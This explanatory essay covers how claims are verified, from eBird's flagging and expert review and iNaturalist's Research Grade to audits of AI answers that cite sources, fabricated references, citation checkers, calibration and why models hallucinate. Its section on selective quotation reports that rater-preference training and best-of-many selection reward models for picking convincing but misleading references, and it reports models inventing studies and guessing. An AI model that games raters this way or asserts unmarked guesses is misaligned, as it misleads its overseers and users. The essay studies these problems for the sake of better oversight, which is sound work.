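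Agreement between people and AI is also weaker evidence if the AI learned from people's labels, as the Serengeti model did. In *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty*, Hockerts, Stewart and colleagues (2026) trained models on volunteers' labels from Kenya and tested them against experts' labels. Models trained on images with at least 66% agreement among volunteers were more accurate than models trained only on unanimous ones, particularly on difficult images, apparently because requiring unanimity left too few hard examples to learn from.

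In that comparison, each species had an equal number of training images. When the team used all the available images, so that common species dominated as they do in the wild, the models got better at identifying common species and worse at identifying rare ones. Their mistakes also became more like the volunteers'. If such a model and a crowd of volunteers both call an animal a Thomson's gazelle, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model may have learned the same confusion from earlier volunteers.

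## Wildlife records that are flagged and sent to experts

eBird, an online database that the Cornell Lab of Ornithology started in 2002, has collected more than two billion bird observations, which scientists use to map where species live and when they migrate. Most of the observations have no photograph or recording, so they can't be shown to 25 people the way a camera-trap photograph can. Nobody could check them all, so eBird accepts the ordinary ones automatically and sends the unusual ones to someone who knows the local birds.

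### One early pewee

*How eBird Vermont Checks Your Observations* (Massa, 2025) explains what happens when a birdwatcher in Vermont reports an eastern wood-pewee, a small flycatcher, in the last week of March, well before the species normally returns.

The app's default list leaves out species not expected at that place and season, so the birdwatcher has to search for the pewee and add it. The app then applies a regional filter, a spreadsheet giving the highest number of each species that one person should report in that county, or group of counties, on that date. For a pewee in March the limit is zero, so the app flags the record and asks her for comments. The filter also flags an unusually high count of a common bird, or any report of a varied thrush, a western bird whose limit in Vermont is zero all year.

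The record then goes to a volunteer reviewer with expert knowledge of the area. He can confirm it at once if she has supplied a good photograph, recording or description, or if many people have seen the same bird. He may ask for less evidence from an observer he knows to be reliable, though birdwatchers sometimes argue about who deserves this. Otherwise he emails her for details. If she doesn't reply within 14 days, the record normally becomes "unconfirmed", so it stays on her personal list but eBird leaves it out of its public maps and data. She can get the decision reversed later by sending better evidence.

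The reviewer can confirm a mistaken record or leave a correct one unconfirmed. In one of Massa's versions, the bird was a starling, which can mimic other species. The birdwatcher's short recording sounds like a pewee, so the reviewer confirms the record, which is a false pass. In the other version, she really saw a pewee but wrote only "I know what I saw!", so the reviewer reasonably leaves the record unconfirmed. He needs to know a lot about birds to make either decision, but he can only judge the evidence she sends.

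### How many records the reviewers see

*Emergent Filters* (Kelling, Yu and colleagues, 2011) reports that eBird flagged 4% of the nearly 18 million observations that people submitted in 2010. *Improving Data Quality in eBird* (Kelling, 2018) reports that by March 2018, reviewers had examined almost 23 million of the half a billion observations in the database. This took more than 190,000 hours, or about 30 seconds per record. At that pace, reviewing everything would have taken more than four million hours.

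According to Kelling's 2018 figure, reviewers validated 57% of the records they evaluated. In 2010, they marked only 1.5% of the flagged records as invalid. The two figures measure different things, because a record can go unvalidated without being judged wrong, for instance when the observer never answers the email. This makes it hard to tell what share of flagged records are mistakes, but if the reviewers are usually right, most flags are false alarms.

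These false alarms take fairly little effort to resolve, since the observer writes a few lines of description and the reviewer spends half a minute. *Confirming rare birds and high counts* explains that staff at FeederWatch, a related project for people who count birds at feeders, clear the majority of flagged reports without asking anything further. Some false alarms occur only because the filters are crude. A county filter cannot allow Bicknell's thrush on a mountain and flag it in the valley below. Virginia DWR, the state's wildlife agency, quotes a volunteer who found about 20 regional filters for all of Virginia in 2015 and wants to replace them with more local ones.

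### Errors that look normal

The filter checks whether a report is plausible, not whether the observer identified the bird correctly. In Vermont, beginners often report the rare red-headed woodpecker when they have seen the common red-bellied woodpecker. The filter can catch this mistake because the reported species is rare there. If someone reports a red-headed woodpecker as a red-bellied one, the report looks plausible, so no reviewer sees it.

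*Assessing veracity of web-based citizen science projects* (2026), by Henry Streby and three anonymous colleagues, reports a test of the filter. They created 196 fictional birdwatchers across the United States and, in 2017, submitted 19,295 invented observations of species that eBird classed as expected for the place and date. eBird accepted every one. About 94% of real submissions are also of expected species, so nearly all records entered the database without anyone reviewing them.

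Many of the birds in the invented records were probably there, because the team copied about three-quarters of the species on lists that apparently real birdwatchers had submitted from the same places within the previous few days. The test shows that eBird cannot detect whether anybody looked for the birds, which matters if people cheat or use bots. It provides little evidence about how often honest observers make mistakes.

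Gorleri and Areta (2022), in *Misidentifications in citizen science bias the phenological estimates*, re-examined 4,399 photographs of two nearly identical South American flycatchers. In a summary for the British Ornithologists' Union, they report that only 2% of the photographs labelled as Chilean elaenia were wrong, compared with 173 of 1,348 (13%) labelled as small-billed elaenia. Most of the 173 were really Chilean elaenias. The errors were concentrated in autumn, when young Chilean elaenias migrate through the other species' range, and at worst only 28.6% of the small-billed labels were right. The uncorrected records made small-billed elaenias appear to leave two weeks later than they do. Collecting more records would not have helped, because observers tended to make the same mistake. A specialist could see the errors in the photographs, but both species are ordinary in that region,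 so the filter gave specialists no reason to check them.

The error rate may be higher for birds that nobody photographed. *eBird data will never be reliable for some species*, a December 2025 blog post, points out that an observer with a photograph can study it later and correct a mistake made in the field. Nobody knows how many mistakes people catch this way, so the error rate in photographed records cannot be applied to records without photographs.

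A stricter filter would catch some of these errors. Kelling and colleagues tried one in Jefferson County, New York. The filter written by a local expert allowed swamp and savannah sparrows there in every month, although nobody had ever reported either to eBird before mid-April. The new filter used past records to work out when people usually report each species. It flagged more than 3,000 of the county's roughly 73,000 observations, while the expert's filter flagged 750. To reduce the reviewers' workload, a second program accepted unusual records from observers it rated as experienced. This brought the workload back to about what it was under the expert's filter. The records that were still flagged showed subtler problems, such as inexperienced observers reporting American tree sparrows too early in autumn, when they had probably seen chipping sparrows.

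The results were preliminary. Kelling and colleagues did not report how many of the newly flagged records were wrong, and the program gave low ratings to several people known to be very good at identifying birds. It also flags a record only when the date is unusual, so it would still miss one species mistaken for another at a time of year when both are common.

How much this matters depends on what the data are for. UC Davis' *Can Citizen Science be Trusted?* describes a study which found that eBird and iNaturalist, a site for recording all kinds of organisms, reliably capture bird migration patterns in northern California and Nevada. The OECD's *Advancing the productivity of science with citizen science and artificial intelligence* notes that a map of a species' range can tolerate some errors, but a single false record can badly disrupt an early-warning system for certain species.

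### Agreement on iNaturalist

On iNaturalist, a record needs a photograph or sound recording to reach "Research Grade", the site's mark for records that researchers can use. At least two people must have identified the organism, and more than two-thirds of them must agree on the species. The observer counts as one of them, so one other person's agreement can be enough. Until the record reaches Research Grade, it is normally marked "Needs ID". *Community Science*, a 2026 study of small mammals, cites a median wait of around four hours.

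iNaturalist has measured its accuracy by drawing random records, asking experienced users to identify them again, and assuming that these users are right. In the second of these experiments, iNaturalist (2024) estimated that 97% of Research Grade records were correct, compared with 79% of those marked "Needs ID". The label therefore sorts records well. eBird has no comparable figure for the records its filter lets through. According to iNaturalist's *Observation Accuracy Experiment v0.4 is Underway* (2024), the fourth experiment put Research Grade accuracy at 95%, and the four together had covered 12,464 Research Grade records. The experienced users could also leave a record as uncertain, so not all of the other 5% need be errors.

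Accuracy is highest, above 90%, for common plants, insects and birds in North America and Europe. A user in *Accuracy Experiment*, a forum discussion of a 2026 experiment with 10,000 records, notes that accuracy was lowest for organisms with 100 or fewer observations on the site, and also lower for fungi and protozoa. *Community Science* found negligible error for distinctive small mammals but an error rate of about 20% for northern flying squirrels, which are easy to confuse with southern flying squirrels in photographs.

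The experienced users may be wrong too. *Quantifying effectiveness and best practices for bumblebee identification from photographs* warns that studies of this kind generally assume the experts' answers are correct, although there has been little research on how often experts misidentify bees from photographs.

Agreement is also weaker evidence if the second person copies the first, though the record gets the same Research Grade label either way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each identifier is right 85% of the time and that everyone who is wrong picks the same similar species. If two people decide independently, both are right 72% of the time and both are wrong 2% of the time, so about 97% of the records they agree on are correct. If the second person always copies the first, only 85% are correct. If the second person copies half the time, about 90% are.

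The site's AI makes copying easier because it suggests a name from the photograph. The observer may accept the suggestion, and a second user may agree because the name looks reasonable. The two votes then amount to one guess by the software. The OECD essay explains that users' identifications are also used to train the AI, so it could be trained on its own mistakes. An overall accuracy figure does not show how often this happens. *Crowdsourcing the identification of organisms* reports that on iSpot, a similar site, only one name was proposed for 85% of 156,491 British records. This may be because most of the organisms were easy to identify, or because few people were willing to question the first answer. People can also agree on a wrong name without copying. In *Crowdsourcing snake identification with online communities of professional herpetologists*, 57 of 79 people gave the same wrong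 name for one rattlesnake.

### How other schemes check their records

Most schemes still depend on experts. Baker, Drury and colleagues (2021), in *The Verification of Ecological Citizen Science Data*, reviewed 259 ecological recording schemes and found how 142 of them verify records. Experts checked records in 118 schemes, users reached a consensus in 24, and software checked records in 14, with some schemes using more than one method. The review found no information on the other 117, which may still verify their records.

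All 14 schemes that used software also used another method for some records, most often expert review. *Mechanisms for Data Quality and Validation in Citizen Science*, an earlier survey by Wiggins, Newman and colleagues, covered 60 mostly North American projects. Eleven of them filtered unusual reports automatically, and all 11 also had experts review records.

Baker and colleagues propose that recording schemes let software or users check most records and send the flagged ones to experts. Users could check photographed records of well-known species by agreeing on the identification. Software could check the date, the place and the observer's past accuracy, which helps when there is no photograph. Experts would check records of rare or invasive species, species new to the scheme, and species outside their usual range or habitat. eBird already does something similar, but the review did not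 test whether this approach produces fewer errors than having experts check every record. It would also leave look-alike species unchecked by experts unless someone who knew they were easily confused had set the software to flag them.

### What makes a flag useful

eBird's filter flags a pewee reported in March however sure the observer is. This matters because people who misidentify a bird often don't realise it. An AI that states doubts about its own claims is more like a birdwatcher who flags only the records she feels unsure about. eBird's checks become less independent of the observer when reviewers go easier on people they know.

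The flag also leads to a decision. A flagged record stays out of eBird's public data until a reviewer confirms it, though alerts about rare birds go out before the review. Wikipedia's "citation needed" tag, by contrast, leaves the claim in the article, where it may stay for years.

Streby and colleagues' audit shows both the benefit and the drawback of this default. Besides ordinary made-up records, the audit included 93 made-up records that were just outside what eBird expected, such as a fox sparrow in Ohio a few days late, with notes like "Saw Well". Reviewers accepted 27 of the 93 (29%) without asking any questions. The other 66 never entered the public data, in some cases perhaps because no reviewer looked at them. Keeping these false records out was correct, but a true record that was flagged and never reviewed would also have been kept out. The audit does not show what happens when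 reviewers do ask questions, because the university's ethics board barred the team from using data gathered after the team had replied to a reviewer's email.

Finally, someone competent has to review the flagged records. In 2018 eBird had more than 1,300 volunteer reviewers but struggled to find them in places such as Kamchatka, in Russia's far east. Staff searched birdwatching mailing lists there for anyone who seemed to know the area. iNaturalist does not assign records to anyone, and one user in the forum discussion complains that the backlog keeps growing while new specialists only "trickle in".

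Even a competent reviewer needs accurate evidence. eBird warns that AI editing tools can invent details of a bird's plumage, often without the contributor noticing. Someone who sharpens a blurred photograph of a common sparrow could produce an image with the markings of a rare one, and a reviewer who knows those markings well would have good reason to confirm the rare species.

### Early arrivals and moving ranges

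False alarms do the most harm when they hide a real change. If a warmer climate brings pewees back to Vermont earlier, the first reports will look like mistakes. Suppose reviewers receive 100 early reports without good evidence and reject them all. If ten are true, they exclude 90 false records but lose ten real ones. If the birds start arriving earlier and 50 are true, the same policy discards 50 real records that would have shown the change. Baker and colleagues recognise this risk and recommend updating the rules as unexpected sightings accumulate.

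Streby and colleagues go much further, arguing that eBird rejects about 71% of true observations just outside its expectations and up to 100% of those further outside, so its maps largely reproduce what its reviewers already believed. The 71% comes from the invented records, which they reason a reviewer could not have told from true ones. But a birdwatcher who has seen an unusual bird may have a photograph, or a fuller description than "Saw Well", so the rate for true records is probably lower. In a comment on *Assessing veracity of web-based citizen science projects*, Alexander Lin-Moore objects that keeping out most of the flagged fakes shows the system working as intended. He adds that the team could have tested its claim about ranges by comparing eBird with other data on birds known to have spread, but did not.

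Streby and colleagues also disagree with other accounts about what happens to rejected records. They say these are typically removed from the observer's account and permanently lost. Massa says the observer keeps them, and Kelling and colleagues wrote in 2011 that eBird retains every record with its flags and review history. If the records survive, reviewers who later learn that pewees now arrive in March can go back and confirm the early ones, though someone has to make the effort to do so.

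A species' disappearance is harder to notice. If a bird dies out in a county, the filter still accepts reports of it, so mistaken ones pass without review. These reports make the bird seem to still live there, so reviewers have little reason to change the filter. Someone who knows the county's birds has to notice that the reports are wrong and set the limit to zero.

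## AI answers that cite their sources

eBird asks for evidence when a record looks unusual. Many AI systems now attach evidence to most of what they write, as links or quotations, so the man with back pain can open a source for almost any sentence in his chatbot's answer. Developers first trained models to do this for the benefit of a different overseer, the person paid to rate answers during training.

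### How models learned to cite

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that could search the web, open pages and save passages as references before writing an answer. Raters compared pairs of answers, and the team used the raters' preferences to improve the model. Because the answers came with references, raters mostly had to judge whether the saved passages supported them, which is easier than researching each question independently and produces more agreement between raters.

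Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) went further in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* with DeepMind's GopherCite, which supports each answer with an exact quotation from a web page. Software restricts the quotation to text on the page as the model writes it, so nobody has to check that the quotation is genuine.

The team trained GopherCite in a loop. Raters judged whether each of the model's answers was a plausible reply and whether its quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. They also chose which of two answers they preferred. The team trained the model to imitate the answers that had passed both tests, then used 33,242 rated pairs to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer a rater would prefer. Finally, they trained GopherCite by reinforcement learning to write answers that the reward model scored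 highly, and repeated the process with the improved model. To answer a new question, GopherCite could write up to 64 drafts and present the one with the highest score.

Raters found the best version's answers both plausible and supported for 80% of 115 short factual questions and 67% of 121 questions that needed an explanation. Reference answers prepared by people scored 83.5% on the factual questions. When the model declined to answer the roughly 30% of questions on which its drafts scored worst, its results on the rest rose to about 90% for factual questions and 80% for those needing an explanation.

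### Supported but false

Menick and colleagues also tried GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers. Raters judged 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the model answered "wings" and quoted a page containing the company's slogan. It could hardly have found a quotation for the true answer, because few people write that energy drinks don't give you wings. Like Wikipedia's rule, a rule that every claim needs a quotation favours published claims.

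Training on raters' preferences can also encourage selective quotation. A rater who sees one passage from one study cannot tell if nine others found the opposite. GopherCite's reward model had the same limitation, since it received only the passage GopherCite had chosen. Nakano and colleagues warn that their training rewards models for picking references that raters will find convincing, even if these misrepresent the evidence as a whole. They expect the problem to grow as models become more capable and questions get harder.

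Choosing the best of many drafts makes an answer more likely to mislead, even if every quotation is genuine and nobody intends to deceive. Suppose that 5% of drafts rely on a misleading passage, and that raters find such a passage more convincing than an honest one. The draft they rate highest out of 64 will then mislead if at least one of the 64 does. If the drafts are independent, the probability of that is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%.

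One safeguard is to tell raters which sources to trust. Nakano and colleagues did this, but they say it required difficult judgement calls that not everyone would agree with. The raters needed less expertise partly because the people who wrote their instructions had already decided what makes a source trustworthy.

### Two ways to score citations

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defines two measures for auditing answers that cite sources. Citation recall is the share of claims fully supported by their citations. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to. A citation that supports only part of a claim counts towards precision if the claim's other citations support the rest.

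Suppose the chatbot's answer about painkillers makes ten claims and has eight citations. Five claims each cite one source that supports the whole claim. A sixth, that the drug causes constipation and drowsiness, has two citations, one for each effect. A seventh cites a page that does not support it, and the last three cite nothing. Six of the ten claims are fully supported, so recall is 60%. Seven of the eight citations support all or part of their claim, so precision is 87.5%. If the man clicked on every citation, he would find only one bad one, and might not notice that four of the ten claims have no support.

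A system can score well on either measure alone without being very useful. If it cited the entire web after every sentence, its recall would be high but its precision very low. Citing a supporting source for only one safe claim out of ten would give it 100% precision and 10% recall. Even perfect scores on both would not show whether the sources are right and fairly chosen.

Liu and colleagues took the word "verifiability" from Wikipedia, but their standard is stricter. They require a citation for every statement about the world, even one as obvious as "the Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. The overseer therefore doesn't have to guess which claims someone might challenge.

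In early 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 questions to each of four AI search engines and had 34 people rate the responses. On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences in an answer, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. The answers that raters found more helpful tended to have less accurate citations. Liu and colleagues suspect that some systems copied closely from web pages, which made their citations accurate but filled their answers with irrelevant text.

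### Audits of search assistants and research agents

Research agents now run dozens of searches and write long reports with links throughout. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models as research agents on questions from a set of 130. They checked whether each cited link worked, whether the page was on the same subject as the claim, and whether it supported the claim's facts. An AI judge did the last two checks.

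For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but only 39% to 77% of citations passed the factual check. Wiki Education found the same pattern in AI-written Wikipedia articles. Newer models were not always better, as 77% of Claude Opus 4.5's citations passed, compared with 54% for its successor, Opus 4.6.

These rates look poor compared with Baethge and Jergas's estimate that about 17% of statements in the medical literature misreport their sources. The comparison is rough, because Onweller and colleagues count a citation as a failure whenever the judge is uncertain. They also treat a link at the end of a passage as the citation for every uncited sentence before it, though the model may not have meant it to cover them all.

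More searching made the citations worse. When the team raised the limit on an agent's searches and other actions from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's score on the factual check fell from 79% to 17%, and Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%. The links still worked and led to relevant pages. Onweller and colleagues think models mix up facts when they have to combine too many passages. Longer research may also produce more specific claims, which are easier to get wrong. Someone who asks for a more thorough report may therefore get one that needs more checking.

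Some research systems divide the work among several agents, so a mistake can enter at any stage. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) proposes sampling sentences from each agent's work to find which agent introduces the errors. An overseer could use this to decide where to check, but only if the system keeps its intermediate notes.

Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, also tested AI search engines and research agents for balance by giving them debate questions. They called an answer one-sided unless it included statements both for and against. 54.7% of the answers from GPT-5's research mode and 94.8% of those from Microsoft Copilot's were one-sided. Checking whether both sides appear takes little knowledge of the subject, so a layman could use this test as a partial check on selection. It does not show whether each side received the weight it deserves, and it would raise a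 false alarm on a question where all the evidence is on one side.

The same audit found citation accuracy of 40% to 80%, depending on the system. In Perplexity's research mode, 97.5% of statements had no support in any of the listed sources. A figure that high may partly reflect mistakes by the AI judge, whose verdicts on 100 test cases correlated only moderately (0.62) with human verdicts.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, used only human judges for its study *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from its member organisations rated more than 3,000 answers to questions about the news, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them (EBU, 2025). Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31%, and major accuracy errors affected 20%. According to EBU and BBC, 72% of answers from Google's Gemini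 had a significant sourcing problem, compared with under 25% for every other assistant.

ASIS International reports that, on questions about BBC news, the share of assistants' answers with significant problems fell from 51% in a study published in February 2025 to 37% in the EBU study. The journalists were also well placed to notice when an assistant misrepresented their own outlet, which ordinary readers would often miss.

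### Medical answers

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, built a program called SourceCheckup to audit medical answers. GPT-4 wrote 1,200 questions based on medical web pages, and five AI systems answered them and listed their sources. GPT-4 then split each answer into single statements and checked each one against every listed source. A statement passed if any source supported it.

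Without web search, between 41% and 69% of the models' links led to a real page. With web search, 99% of GPT-4's links did, but 31% of its statements still had no support, partly because more than a fifth of its answers listed no sources. Search almost eliminated the errors that anyone can catch with one click, but many of the errors that take careful reading to catch remained.

Only 54% of GPT-4's answers with search had support for every statement. This is poor, but if each of the six statements in a typical answer had an independent 69% chance of support, the overall rate per statement, only about 11% of answers would have been fully supported. The unsupported statements must therefore have clustered in certain answers. This helps an overseer with little time, because if the first two or three statements he checks have good sources, the rest are more likely to have them too.

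The results also depended on where the question came from. Around 80% of the answers were fully supported when the question came from a Mayo Clinic page written for patients, but only around 30% when it came from a forum where people ask doctors for advice. The man with back pain would probably ask a question more like those on the forum. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) repeated the audit with seven models and 800 questions and got much the same result for GPT-4o with web search.

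A 2026 audit of five chatbots found that their references were 40% complete on average and that no chatbot produced a fully accurate reference list (BMJ Future Health, 2026). The auditors had worded their questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation (CIDRAP, *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*), so everyday questions might have given better results.

Specialists can find errors that comparing an answer with its sources would not reveal. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, researchers had two models draft updates to a treatment guideline for a rare lymphoma, and reviewed the drafts by hand. They found 62 errors in GPT's draft and 36 in Gemini's. GPT had invented 12 studies and extracted the wrong data from real ones in 15 cases. A layman could have caught the invented studies with a search engine and many of the extraction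 errors by comparing numbers. But both models also described modest benefits as "practice-changing", and to object to that, a layman would have to know how much benefit it takes to change how doctors treat this cancer.

### References to papers that do not exist

Whether a cited paper exists is the easiest of these questions to answer, and it can be checked across millions of papers at once. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central, a collection of published biomedical articles, and from three sites for preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. It estimates that papers posted or published on these four sites in 2025 contain 146,932 fabricated references.

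They extracted the title from each reference and searched for it in two large databases of academic work, allowing for small differences in spelling. This matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed entries that were probably not academic works, such as news articles, and cleaned up titles that the software had read badly. After another search, 1.54% remained unmatched. They then looked for these on Google Scholar and accepted a reference if they found the work itself or consistent signs that several papers had cited the same title.

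An unmatched reference may still be genuine, since it may be an obscure report or have a garbled title. Zhao and colleagues therefore did not call any particular reference fabricated. The share of unmatched references was steady until ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and then rose sharply, so they treated the earlier level as ordinary error and counted only the excess. By August 2025, when their data end, the excess was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, a preprint site for the social sciences. The total for 2025 assumes that the trend continued until December. It is probably too low, because the method misses references that attach a false claim or the wrong authors to a real title.

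Another audit produced a much smaller number. CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find* reports that researchers searched millions of biomedical papers and found just over 4,000 with references to research that does not exist. The number may be smaller partly because anyone who names individual papers needs a stricter standard to avoid accusing honest authors.

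Checking whether a reference exists takes no expertise, yet moderation, peer review and editing missed most fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the non-existent references submitted to arXiv, the largest preprint site they studied, got past its moderators. They also followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references into journals, and found that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained after peer review and editing. More prestigious journals did little better, except for the top tenth.

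The main reason seems to be that nobody was responsible for checking references. ArXiv's moderators look for papers that are unsuitable in other ways. They did reject papers with fabricated references more often than others, presumably because those papers had other faults. But most of the fabrications were scattered thinly through papers that looked respectable. A paper in PubMed Central averages about 51 references, and about one reference in 370 was fabricated. A reviewer who looked up every reference would check about seven papers for each fabrication found. At a minute per reference, this would take about six hours, and reviewers are usually unpaid.

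Expertise gives less protection against fabricated references than one might expect. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) notes that several expert reviewers can read a paper without noticing a fabricated reference, because it has the right format and suits its context. Zhao and colleagues found that the real people named in fabricated references tend to be prolific and highly cited researchers. A specialist who sees a familiar name on a plausible title may be less likely to look it up than a layman with a checklist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an audit which found that even at three language technology conferences, the share of papers with fabricated references rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025.

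### Programs that check citations

A program can do this tedious work. The simplest kind looks up each reference and flags those it cannot find, but most of its flags may be false alarms. The database searches in Zhao and colleagues' procedure left 1.54% of references unmatched, while only about 0.3% of all references were fabricated. If a journal had stopped after those searches, roughly four flags in five would have been wrong. That is tolerable because the author can clear a false alarm by sending a copy of the cited paper. For dead web links, *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* recommends looking in the Internet Archive, which can show whether the page ever existed.

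This check may become less reliable as fabricated references spread. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for works that exist only as references in other papers. Their procedure would accept such a title if enough papers had copied it. The made-up name "Brazilian aardvark" gained acceptance through the same kind of copying. A program can avoid this error by requiring a copy of the work rather than a record of it, but it would then wrongly flag more old books that nobody has scanned.

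Other programs use a language model to judge whether the source supports the claim. SourceCheckup is among the better tested. Three doctors judged 284 pairs of statements and sources, and the program agreed with individual doctors about 85% of the time. Any two doctors also agreed with each other 85% of the time on average, so the program did roughly as well as another doctor would have. It agreed with the majority of the doctors 88% of the time, but this doesn't show that it is better than a doctor, because a majority verdict is less erratic than one person's. When doctors reviewed 110 statements that the program had flagged as unsupported, they agreed with it on 105.

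A checker this accurate is useful for sorting claims. Suppose that 30 of 100 claims lack support and that the checker classifies 88% of each kind correctly. It flags about 26 of the unsupported claims and eight of the supported ones. About 65 claims pass, including about four unsupported ones, so the unsupported share falls from 30% of all claims to under 6% of those that pass. Someone still has to read the roughly 35 flagged claims.

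The result also depends on what the checker looks for. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a paper on training research agents, instructs an AI judge of citation precision to accept a passage if it supports some key points of the claim. The 1980 letter would pass this test as support for the chatbot's sentence about addiction, because it reports that addiction was rare. It would fail under Liu and colleagues' definition, because it doesn't support the claim about patients in general. Two systems can therefore have the same reported precision even when one is much more careful than the other. If developers train a model to satisfy the looser test, it gets no extra reward for meeting the stricter one.

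The calculations above assume that the checker's mistakes are independent of the writer's. But both are language models, often trained on similar text, and they may misread the same passages. Suppose a model writes 1,000 claims and misreads its source in 100 of them. An independent checker that is right 88% of the time lets 12 of these through. Now suppose that 50 of the 100 errors are dropped qualifications, such as "in hospital", and that the checker misses 90% of those. It then lets through 45 of them and six of the other 50 errors, or 51 in all. Its overall accuracy falls only from 88% to 84%, so someone looking at that figure alone could easily miss that the number of errors let through had more than quadrupled.

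Wu and colleagues looked for one form of this problem, a checker that favours its own model's answers. They found no sign of it: GPT-4 agreed with the doctors on 88% of pairs from its own answers and 89% from Claude's. But this does not rule out a weakness that both models share. A more direct test would be to take claims that their sources do support, remove a qualification from each, and count how many of the altered claims the checker catches. As with the hidden tests for volunteers, somebody would first have to think of the kind of mistake to plant.

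## AI answers that mark what is unconfirmed

A checker that reads a finished answer finds only the kinds of mistake it looks for. Demanding flags requires the system that wrote the answer to mark its doubtful claims. The man with back pain could then look up the marked claims, or take them to his doctor, and spend less time on the rest.

An AI system can flag a doubtful claim in several ways. The simplest is to decline to answer. It can also state a probability, hedge with words like "may", or leave out an uncertain detail, such as by giving a season instead of a date. It can label a claim as unsourced, as Wikipedia's editors do with "citation needed". After a longer piece of work, it can write a separate report on what it skipped or got wrong.

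A layman can check an "unsourced" label by looking for a reference. A probability or a hedge is harder to check because, unlike a flag from eBird's filter, it depends on the AI's estimate of its own chance of error.

### Calibration

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a chatbot makes 100 claims with 90% confidence and another 100 with 60% confidence. If 90 of the first group and 60 of the second are true, it is perfectly calibrated. If only 70 of the first group are true, it is overconfident, and a reader who trusts the 90% figure will accept 30 errors while expecting 10.

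A flag helps a reader decide which claims to check only if flagged claims are wrong more often than unflagged ones. Calibration alone does not guarantee this. In the calibrated case, 150 of the 200 claims are true, so the chatbot would also be perfectly calibrated if it gave every claim a 75% chance of being true, but the reader would not know which ones to check. If the chatbot flags the hundred claims it is less sure of, 40% of the flagged claims are wrong, compared with 10% of the others. If it flags a hundred at random, the error rate is 25% in both groups, so the flags do not help the reader choose.

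Anyone can do this counting, but experts must first write the answers to the test questions so that the counter knows which claims were true. The result also holds only for questions like the ones tested. A chatbot that is well calibrated on pharmacology exam questions may be badly calibrated on a rambling question about one person's back problem.

### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. The paper, three of whose four authors worked at OpenAI, tries to explain why models produce such plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations, when they could decline to answer.

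Part of the explanation is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Kalai and colleagues compare writing valid statements with sorting valid statements from errors. They prove that a model's error rate when writing is at least roughly twice its error rate when sorting an even mixture of the two. A model rarely misspells anything because spelling follows patterns that let it sort good spelling from bad, but birthdays follow no pattern, so it cannot work out one it has not learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage.

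*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, shows that a model which predicts text well should produce some falsehoods even under ideal conditions. But the calibration in the title concerns the probabilities that a model gives to pieces of text, and the result does not mean that every model must assert falsehoods. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would assert none, though it would imitate human writing poorly and be useless.

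Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know" at the right moments. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a probability *p* of being right, guessing has an expected score of *p*, while abstaining scores 0. Guessing therefore has the higher expected score however small *p* is, even when the model picks a birthday at random.

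A test that gives no credit for "I don't know" can rank a model that guesses above one that admits ignorance. Suppose two models each know 60 of the 100 answers on a test. One declines to answer the other 40 questions and scores 60. The other guesses at all 40, gets ten right and scores 70, but also gives 30 wrong answers without marking them as guesses. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers on a scale, and may still rate an admission of ignorance below a passable answer that contains an invented fact.

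Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. If a model should answer only when it is more than *t* confident, a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If its confidence is *p*, its expected score for answering is *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. For a threshold of 90%, the penalty is nine points. A model that is 80% sure would score 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 on average and should decline, while one that is 95% sure would score 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 and should answer. For a threshold of 50%, the penalty is one point, so the model that is 80% sure should answer too. In the 100-question example, a one-point penalty leaves the cautious model at 60 and lowers the guesser's score to 40.

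Kalai and colleagues want to change the established tests rather than add new ones, because a model that abstains sensibly would gain on one special test and go on losing on all the others. Some school exams have used penalties of this kind, including earlier versions of the American SAT. Stating the threshold also makes a useful audit possible. An auditor can put the same questions to a model with thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, and see whether it declines more often each time and whether the answers it still gives are right often enough. The paper calls this behavioural calibration. It requires no stated probabilities, which can sound absurd in conversation. (One of its examples is a chatbot that is "1/365 certain" of a birthday.)

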